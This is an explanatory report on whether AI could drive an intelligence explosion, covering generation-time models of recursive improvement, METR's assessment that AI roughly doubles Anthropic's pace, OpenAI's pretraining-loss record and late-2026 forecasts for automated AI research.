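In the basic equation, every improvement takes effect immediately. In practice, a company has to test a new method, train a model with it and deploy the model before it can help with the next improvement. The length of this cycle, called the generation time, determines what kind of growth is possible.

The clearest illustration is a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In it, AIs that do research speed up the computers they run on, so each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before. The doublings take 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Chalmers's "speed explosion" gives the same series.

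Now suppose a round can never take less than three months, because a factory or a training run needs at least that long. The first four rounds still take 2, 1, ½ and ¼ years, but every round after that takes ¼ of a year too.

| Time since the start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum | Speed with a one-year minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| 3 years | 4× | 4× | 4× |
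| 4 years | Infinite | 32× | 8× |
| 5 years | – | 512× | 16× |

If each round takes at least three months, growth settles into a steady exponential, with rounds coming eight times as often as at the start. Each year still brings eight years of progress at the starting pace. If each round takes at least a year, the pace only doubles.

Ord's general result is that infinite growth requires the generation time to shrink so rapidly that infinitely many rounds fit into a limited time. It is enough for each round to take half as long as the one before. If the second round takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter, and so on, the rounds shrink too slowly. The size of the improvements matters surprisingly little, because even the same small gain each round gives infinite growth if infinitely many rounds fit, and no finite gain per round is large enough otherwise.

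The generation time seems very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some rounds are already very short, since an agent can rewrite its own harness in seconds or minutes. But a better harness for the same model is only a small part of what makes AI better at research, and such gains would probably run out soon. Pretraining takes months, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades to develop.

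Ord therefore thinks an explosion would probably have several phases. Growth would first accelerate as AI made the rounds shorter, then continue at a fast but steady rate once the rounds could get no shorter, and finally level off as the software approached some limit. Even with rounds of a fixed length, growth can keep accelerating if each round brings a larger percentage gain than the last, but it never becomes infinite. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also finds, using a different model, that any fixed delay before an improvement takes effect prevents infinite growth.

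This argument is strong against infinite growth but much weaker against an intelligence explosion, which doesn't require infinite growth. In the earlier example, with an m of 0.5 and software quality tripling every year, the pace increased tenfold after 1.6 years. That would take two years if improvements reached the AI researchers only once every three months, and three years if they arrived once a year.

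Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines the strength of the loop with the length of a round, much as epidemiology does. His "reproduction number" measures how much further improvement one improvement leads to, after allowing for the growing difficulty of the research. The effects build up from round to round if the number is above 1 and die away if it is below 1, as in Naam's example of a loop that is too weak. If the number is 1.5 and a round takes a year, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most 50% a year, however many researchers or chips a company adds. If a round takes three months, the effect can grow about fivefold in a year.

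Burtsev also shows that the loop can sustain itself across an industry even when it can't within any single company. Suppose two companies copy each other, and each improvement at one leads to 0.6 times as much further improvement there and 0.5 times as much at the other. Neither company's loop would sustain itself alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. Data from a single company could therefore make an explosion look less likely than it is. The reproduction number can fall back below 1 as research gets harder, so an explosion might begin and then fade until someone found a fundamentally new approach.

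### Measurements that could settle it

Faster progress, including the acceleration METR has reported at Anthropic, does not by itself show that the fourth step is true. It could come from more chips and staff, or from a one-time boost from AI. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know how much extra progress an improvement in AI causes when everything else stays the same.

Ho and Whitfill recommend experiments, such as randomly giving some of a company's researchers much less compute than others and comparing how many useful methods they find. If researchers with a tenth of the compute found nearly as many, and the methods also worked on the largest models, a shortage of chips would probably not stop an intelligence explosion. If most of their methods failed at full scale, the pessimistic version of Whitfill and Wu's model would look more realistic. Testing the methods at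 full scale requires a very expensive training run, so only a few companies could do it. Other experiments could show how much past progress came from better data rather than better algorithms.

Companies already have some of the other figures. Chan and colleagues want to know how companies divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers, which would improve the estimates of r. Tadepalli's results suggest that the most useful figures are how fast the cost of running the best models at a fixed level of performance is falling, and how much that depends on research effort. Ord suggests that governments could require companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. If these times stayed at several months while AI did more and more of the research, they would limit how fast progress could become.

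Even good measurements of r might not give a clear answer if its true value is close to 1, because a small error could make fading progress look like accelerating progress, or the reverse. r can also change as software improves, so a value above 1 this year might not stay above 1 after another hundredfold improvement. Ord shows that measurements over a limited range can never prove that growth will or won't become infinite, though they can provide evidence either way.

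The evidence might also arrive late. Li and colleagues calculated how many improvements an observer would have to see to tell accelerating progress from steady growth, if improvements arrive at random times. If each one raises software quality by 10% and m is 0.39, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation, Li and colleagues' formula gives about 29 improvements for an error rate of 5%. At the starting pace Chan and colleagues assume, that would take about 11 months, and progress would by then be nearly three times as fast. This assumes an observer who sees every improvement as it happens and knows the original pace exactly. People outside the companies see only published results and finished models, so they would probably need longer.

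## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

AI can make researchers much faster while speeding up AI progress by much less. Suppose a company gets one unit of progress a year from better software and another from training on more chips. AI then makes its researchers nine times as fast, but they have the same number of chips for experiments as before. If researchers' time and experiments matter equally, software improves three times as fast (3 is the square root of 9). The company now makes four units of progress a year, three from software and one from chips, which is twice as many as before.

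Most figures that AI companies publish are about how people work, such as how much code they write. It is much harder to find out how fast the models are improving and how much of that is due to AI. The most thorough attempt so far is METR's study of Anthropic.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse the data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

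On November 5, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate very uncertain and said that a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only statistical error. When METR analysed the data in other reasonable ways, its estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

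The estimate was only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models to the tests more than Anthropic does.

METR also guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72. AI's help alone would therefore make the pace about 1.7 times the old one. Treating AI and the other causes as multipliers gives nearly the same answer, since 1.9^0.8 is about 1.67.

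| Estimate | Overall pace | Pace with only AI's share of the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 1.4 to 2.4 |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The last column assumes that the 80% applies to every row, which METR did not say. The 80% also describes the present, while the 1.9 is an average since October 2025. METR thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, so AI's average contribution over the whole period was probably smaller. But researchers already had some help from AI before October 2025, so a comparison with no AI at all would give a higher figure.

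METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although some researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic's progress is therefore an example of people and AI improving AI together, not of a fully closed loop.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

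In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) uses METR's result to estimate how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and was giving a personal opinion. Growth in training compute has not sped up, so software has to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double, and Cotra uses a range of two to three times. If researchers' time and compute for experiments matter equally, the researchers must work four to nine times as fast to achieve that. Ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up, so Cotra's final guess is about tenfold.

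This is as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passes outside the company. Hiring ten times as many researchers would help less, because they would get in each other's way. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelvefold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close.

The match is weak evidence because the calculation depends heavily on how it weights researchers and experiments. Ho and Whitfill gave compute two-thirds of the weight. With that weighting, researchers would have to be 27 times as fast to make software improve three times as fast. If staff are right about their twelvefold uplift, software would improve only about 2.3 times as fast.

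### What outsiders cannot check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has led many people to shorten their forecasts, but METR says that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and said it wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

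The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders can see the AECI scores and debate the trend, but they cannot see why METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI. They also cannot check its finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding may matter more than the 1.9 figure for the fourth step of the argument, because a bottleneck could turn an accelerating loop into a one-time gain.

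Seeing the secret evidence might not settle the matter. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

METR had the right to tell readers when redactions affected its findings, and it disclosed other weaknesses too. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and improving capabilities. METR also acknowledged that companies could deny it access in future if it criticised redactions. These disclosures make METR more trustworthy, but the public still cannot check the 80% figure independently.

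### The August risk report

Anthropic's public account was less informative than its private evidence. The public version of its August risk report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

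The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a warning threshold at a factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

METR had criticised Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, for relying on a staff survey. In its May review, METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the wording of the questions and the coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of other evidence. It also pointed out that Anthropic's argument had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before automating all of it.

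### Could something else explain the speed-up?

In a response to METR on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers an explanation that doesn't involve AI speeding up research. Scores on the public Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when developers started using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. That acceleration came mainly from OpenAI's models. Scores for Anthropic's models didn't start rising faster until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later.

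AI agents in 2024 were too weak to have caused OpenAI's earlier speed-up, so the pace can double for reasons other than automated research. This partly fits METR's view, since METR also thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. METR and nostalgebraist disagree about why progress is still so fast a year later, and METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted. If Anthropic's pace rose a second time without another large change in training methods, nostalgebraist's explanation would be much less convincing.

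dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that the scores also fit a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. If this reading is right, 1.63 is a better guide to the continuing pace than 1.9, because Anthropic cannot repeat such a jump every year.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding the latest unreleased models also raised the estimate of the total speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. (The earlier 1.7 matches the AI-driven pace only by coincidence.) With only the public models, one can still argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend.

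Even a correct index would measure only part of AI progress. Tests use tasks with answers that can be marked, and developers train models heavily on such tasks. When Epoch AI studied the earlier acceleration around reasoning models, it appeared in their other measures but not in an index based on a test called WeirdML. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. Anthropic could therefore be improving its models twice as fast on well-specified tasks, with a smaller speedup on research that has no clear answer. METR says it is uncertain what the scores mean for real work. Models are also approaching the maximum score on more of Anthropic's tests, which makes further gains harder to measure.

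### What companies report about their own work

Alphabet has reported that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. That share doesn't show how much faster the company works. If people spend as long checking the AI's code as they would have spent writing it themselves, they save no time. Even if AI wrote all of a company's code, the important decisions could take as long as before.

The discussion under a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, covers what it would show if researchers produced more code. Suppose they used to spend half their time coding, every project needs a fixed amount of code, and the other work goes no faster. Even with instant coding, they could finish only twice as many projects, which would need only twice as much code. So if their code output rose eightfold, either the other work also became faster or they wrote code they previously wouldn't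 have bothered with. The second is common, because people try more ideas when each one takes less work. If they find good ideas only as often as before, progress barely changes.

In September, OpenAI reported that its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and that their use of agents is growing faster than other teams' at the company. The researchers contribute code faster and run more experiments. OpenAI believes that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but warns that overall progress probably won't increase as fast as these measures of activity. People still set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up or release a system.

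A follow-up in November separated research inputs from outputs. OpenAI tracked agent use, its cost relative to staff, how researchers spend their time, lines of code changed, experiments, and scores on its own version of the Epoch index. Only the index scores measure the models, and gains can shrink considerably at each step towards them, as they did between tokens and experiments in Naam's comparison.

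Asking staff how much AI helps them can also mislead. In METR's early developer trial, people thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. Even accurate answers about speed can exaggerate the benefit. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and about value, meaning what the person, team or leadership would find valuable. A researcher who used to make one chart by hand might now make ten with AI in the same time. That is ten times as fast, but if the other nine charts are hardly worth having, the value has barely changed. Speed can also understate the benefit when AI makes possible a valuable project that nobody would otherwise have attempted.

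The companies also have reasons to exaggerate, since they sell the coding agents whose benefits they report, and rapid progress attracts investors. But they have reasons to report less, too, because a large speed-up may lead to stricter safeguards and detailed figures help competitors. The public wording in August leaned towards understatement, so companies don't always exaggerate.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

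Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the best way to follow AI's progress is to track how well models predict data. In November, OpenAI published this measure for its models since GPT-3.5, using internal code that it had kept out of training. The measure doesn't depend on staff opinions or test questions.

The measure is called log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. It is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If a model always gave the correct token a probability of 50%, its loss would be 0.69. At 25%, it would be 1.39, so lower is better.

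overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40%. OpenAI says that a model with a loss of about 0.76, or 47%, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A modest-looking change in prediction can therefore go with a very large change in ability, and nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear at which loss.

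Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to training compute, would have suggested a slowdown.

The sevenfold figure compares a short period of fast progress with a long one in which the loss barely fell. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those years, but mostly through later stages of training. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and November 2026, the loss fell from 0.91 to about 0.76, an average of roughly 0.04 a year, or about a quarter of the recent rate.

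gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the recent drop may be mostly OpenAI catching up. By this account, the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problems, applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, and used the large stock of chips it had built up in the meantime. OpenAI's Greg Brockman has described a model from around March 2026, when the loss began to fall faster, as the product of two years' research. gw does not claim to have proved this. But it explains the timing without any help from AI, and if it is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has caught up.

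Raschka would like to see a chart of loss against training compute, which would help to test this. If the newer models reached lower losses only because they used more compute, AI could have contributed little to better methods. If they did much better than older methods would have done with the same compute, then research had sped up, but the chart wouldn't show whether people or AI were responsible.

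The measurement may also be faulty. OpenAI has said that the test set is small, and Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI's models have not all divided text into tokens in the same way, which can change the average loss per token even if the models predict the text equally well. Raw losses from different companies are hard to compare for the same reason.

Loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. He published Anthropic's loss curve in the same article.

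This may partly explain why OpenAI's loss has broken from its earlier trend while two broader capability measures, including the Epoch index, have not. In a research note on December 5, METR suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A model that uses long reasoning well could then match one with better pretraining. METR presents this only as a hypothesis. Until someone confirms it, OpenAI's record is strong evidence that its pretraining has improved quickly in 2026, but weak evidence that its models' overall abilities are improving seven times as fast, or that AI is the cause.

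## What current forecasts say and how they are calculated

The fifth step of the argument is that AI could take over AI research and speed it up soon, perhaps within a few years. Forecasts from late 2026 put the main milestones between early 2027 and 2040 or later. The best-explained forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland. They publish their model, their guesses for its inputs and their reasons for each revision, so anyone can see what a date depends on.

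### How the AI Futures model works

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) sets out a model with three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. This stage ends with the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. To estimate when that will happen, a forecaster guesses what METR time horizon an AI would need to replace the engineers, then extends the trend in time horizons until it reaches that level.

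The model relates the trend to effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A company that triples its training compute and doubles its software's efficiency has six times the effective compute. Progress in the model can therefore slow if the supply of chips, money or staff grows more slowly, and speed up as AI does more of the research. Each doubling of the time horizon can also be easier than the last, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon.

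In the second stage, AI acquires research taste. Automated coding lets a company run experiments faster, and better taste lets it choose more useful experiments and learn more from them. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher. How long the stage lasts depends on how good the AI's taste is when coding becomes automatic, how quickly that taste improves, and how short the company is of compute for experiments.

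In the third stage, AI does all the research. Progress accelerates if research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In some runs of the model, superintelligence follows the Superhuman AI Researcher within months. In others, the acceleration fades and further progress requires more compute. This stage also includes Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model's developers say it converts research ability into general ability only very roughly.

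Forecasters give each uncertain input a range, and software runs the model many times with different combinations of values. The median is the date by which half the runs have reached a milestone. Some inputs come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. Each forecaster then adjusts the result for what the model leaves out. In December 2025, Lifland's inputs gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain mistakes and omits possible shortages of data. He gave a 10% chance to a date before mid-2027 and a 10% chance to one after 2085.

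### What a time-horizon forecast depends on

The simplest version of the first stage needs only one line:

months until the milestone = D × log₂(H / h)

Here h is the current time horizon, H is the horizon that the milestone requires, and D is the doubling time in months. Suppose h is 27 hours, METR's highest figure in November 2026, and an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. The required horizon is 74 times as long as the current one, so reaching it takes 6.2 doublings, or 22 months at 3.6 months per doubling.

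| Horizon required | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | March 2029 | June 2031 |

The dates are almost four years apart, even though they are all based on the same assumption about what agents can do today. They are also based on the horizon for 50% success, whereas the AI Futures Project requires 80%. If the 80% horizon is a quarter as long, reaching it takes two more doublings, which makes the dates about seven months later in the middle column and 14 months later in the last.

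The doubling time may also shrink. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches one working year after 17 months instead of 22, and becomes infinite after three years.

The required horizon is the weakest input because nobody has seen an Automated Coder, and agents do worse on real work than on METR's tasks. Even a long horizon might not be enough. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) called it unlikely that AI would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028, and forecast that even if it did, getting from there to fully automated research would take longer than the time left.

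### Revisions from April 2025 to August 2026

The AI Futures Project's dates have moved in both directions.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | See below | 2028 | 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | Less help from AI before full automation |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
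| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods and evidence |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an intelligence explosion happens in 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the explosion had slipped to 2028 by then, but he still thought 2027 was the most likely year. Other members of the team had later medians. Lifland's median of 2030 was for a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. The blog suggested treating the scenario as 80th-percentile fast, meaning there was roughly a one in five chance that events would move at least that quickly.

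The December 2025 model assumed a smaller speedup in research from AI that can't yet do all of the research itself. This moved the group's median forecast for full coding automation about three to five years later. The shift came more from the new model than from developments in AI since April.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again in April. METR had revised its measurements, and new models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In a simple extrapolation with a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

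By August the group preferred a method that avoids guessing a required horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, extrapolate coding uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a forecast of May 2028.

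The data for these guesses are poor. METR's developer trial suggested an uplift of at most 1.2, which METR thought was too low. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an April survey. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to September 2027. The staff surveys also suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months, after a correction for one unusually strong model. People may exaggerate how much AI helps them, but that distorts the doubling time only if the exaggeration changes over time.

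The group added a third method based on revenue. The leading company's revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Forecasters can therefore guess how much such a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder, convert that revenue into an index score, and estimate when its models would reach that score. Revenue is a fairly indirect measure of coding ability because it also depends on prices and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers.

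Kokotajlo found it encouraging that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him similar dates. But he chose the inputs for all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The forecasters also disagreed widely with one another. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, whereas Brendan Halstead reached 90% only in 2050 and Lifland in 2070.

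### The November 2026 update

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to METR's assessment in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10, five days after the assessment came out. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no large, deliberate slowdown in development. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest, had given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

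METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, the *AI 2027* team's model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's inputs.

The update uses several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Model runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
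| Research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Sometime in 2027 |
| Staff reports of uplift | Mid-2028 |

The research-taste method estimates when AI's research taste will match that of the best human researchers, assuming AI keeps improving at its recent pace. It gives two dates because one calculation allows for uncertainty in the inputs and the other does not.

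The uplift-per-point method extends a pattern in which each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been adding more uplift than the last. The automation-level method extends an Anthropic graph of the share of the company's research done by AI. Davidson's model puts superintelligence about a year away if there is a software-driven explosion, so the Superhuman AI Researcher would come sooner. The method based on staff reports repeats August's uplift calculation for research as a whole. Lifland and colleagues think its assumption of steady exponential growth may be too cautious, but that the staff may be too optimistic.

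The earliest date comes from filtering, which keeps only the runs of the August model that match METR's estimate and takes their median date. Out of 10,000 runs with Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 400 would show AI speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026.

Keeping only the runs that match November's figure works well if the model is sound and only its inputs were uncertain. But the model gave what happened less than a 4% chance, so the model itself may be wrong, and the remaining runs may match the figure by accident. Lifland and colleagues looked for such errors and reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast date moved later, because the speed-up grows more slowly in those runs than in a typical run that matches only November's figure.

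The median filtered run also assumes that AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' taste on tasks with checkable answers. However, Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on open-ended questions and found that they dropped promising lines of research far too soon. Those agents used slightly older models, but their judgment fell far enough short that February 2027 looks too early.

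Most of the November methods depend on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If Anthropic's scores or its staff's reports exaggerate the speed-up, several of the dates are too early for the same reason.

### Others who expect it soon

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Speaking for himself and not for the board, he gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down. By superintelligence he means AI that is much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). This is a more demanding milestone than Top-Expert-Dominating AI, so his forecast is not far from the AI Futures Project's. His reasons include METR's findings and the hundreds of mathematical results that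 AI systems produced in about a month (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. Within about three months, he came to expect AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Unless someone tries to slow progress, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report and others should have changed their forecasts months earlier, when the companies first described how fast they were moving.

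Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also now expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner than he did. By AGI he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. The Chinese outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*, reports that he thought AGI very likely within five years in April, expected it in three to five years in June, and expected it in two to three years by October. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* also reports the October forecast. That forecast puts AGI between late 2028 and late 2029, after the year in which the AI Futures Project expects AI to take over AI research.

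### Reasons to expect later dates

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that forecasters have read too much into METR's report. The report covers how AI speeds up AI research, and has no evidence on whether a system that is superhuman at AI research would soon become superhuman at everything else. Becoming superhuman in other fields may require data that are hard to collect. This is a good objection to the 35% to 65% forecast, because the AI Futures model handles the step from AI research to other fields only roughly. It doesn't affect the forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

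Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. In one model he cites, doubling the growth of experimental compute makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helps no more than before. A company whose researchers become more productive also has good reason to give them more compute. AI would then be part of the cause, but the company could keep up the pace only as long as it could keep adding chips.

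Tadepalli also finds the staff's reports of uplift hard to believe. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its compute, to use the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts these answers into an uplift of about 1.3. This excludes the help GPT-5.2 already gave, so the full uplift is probably higher, but the answers still make a sevenfold or twelvefold uplift look doubtful.

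Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation much later, with a median of 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives a 10% to 20% chance of a software-driven intelligence explosion over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to show that AI could keep improving itself on a fixed stock of chips long enough to cause such an explosion before the gains ran out. He still expects rapid progress, including AI that by the end of 2027 can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

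Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people with later dates may expect equally fast progress on tests but see test scores as weaker evidence of how close AI is to replacing people. If so, another strong year on benchmarks would barely change their forecasts, but seeing agents do most of a company's ordinary work would.

### The forecasts side by side

Surveys and forecasting platforms include more people's views, but the available figures are older. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for AGI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. It also cites a combined forecast from Metaculus and Manifold that gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. Both predate METR's assessment and the mathematical results of 2026.

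| Forecaster | Date made | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI academics | 2023 | AGI, under two definitions | Median 2047 or 2116 | – |
| Metaculus and Manifold combined | By December 2025 | AGI | 50% by 2030 | – |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | In two to three years | None stated |
| AI Futures Project | November 10, 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
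| AI Futures Project | November 10, 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Patel | November 13, 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 | None stated |
| Christiano | November 16, 2026 | AI much better than people at almost everything | About one in three within a year | No slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | November 18, 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat below 50% in 2027 | None stated |
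| Tadepalli | November 22, 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Unlikely by the end of 2027 | None stated |
| Erdil | November 27, 2026 | Software-driven intelligence explosion | 10% to 20% within three years | None stated |
| Erdil | November 27, 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | None stated |

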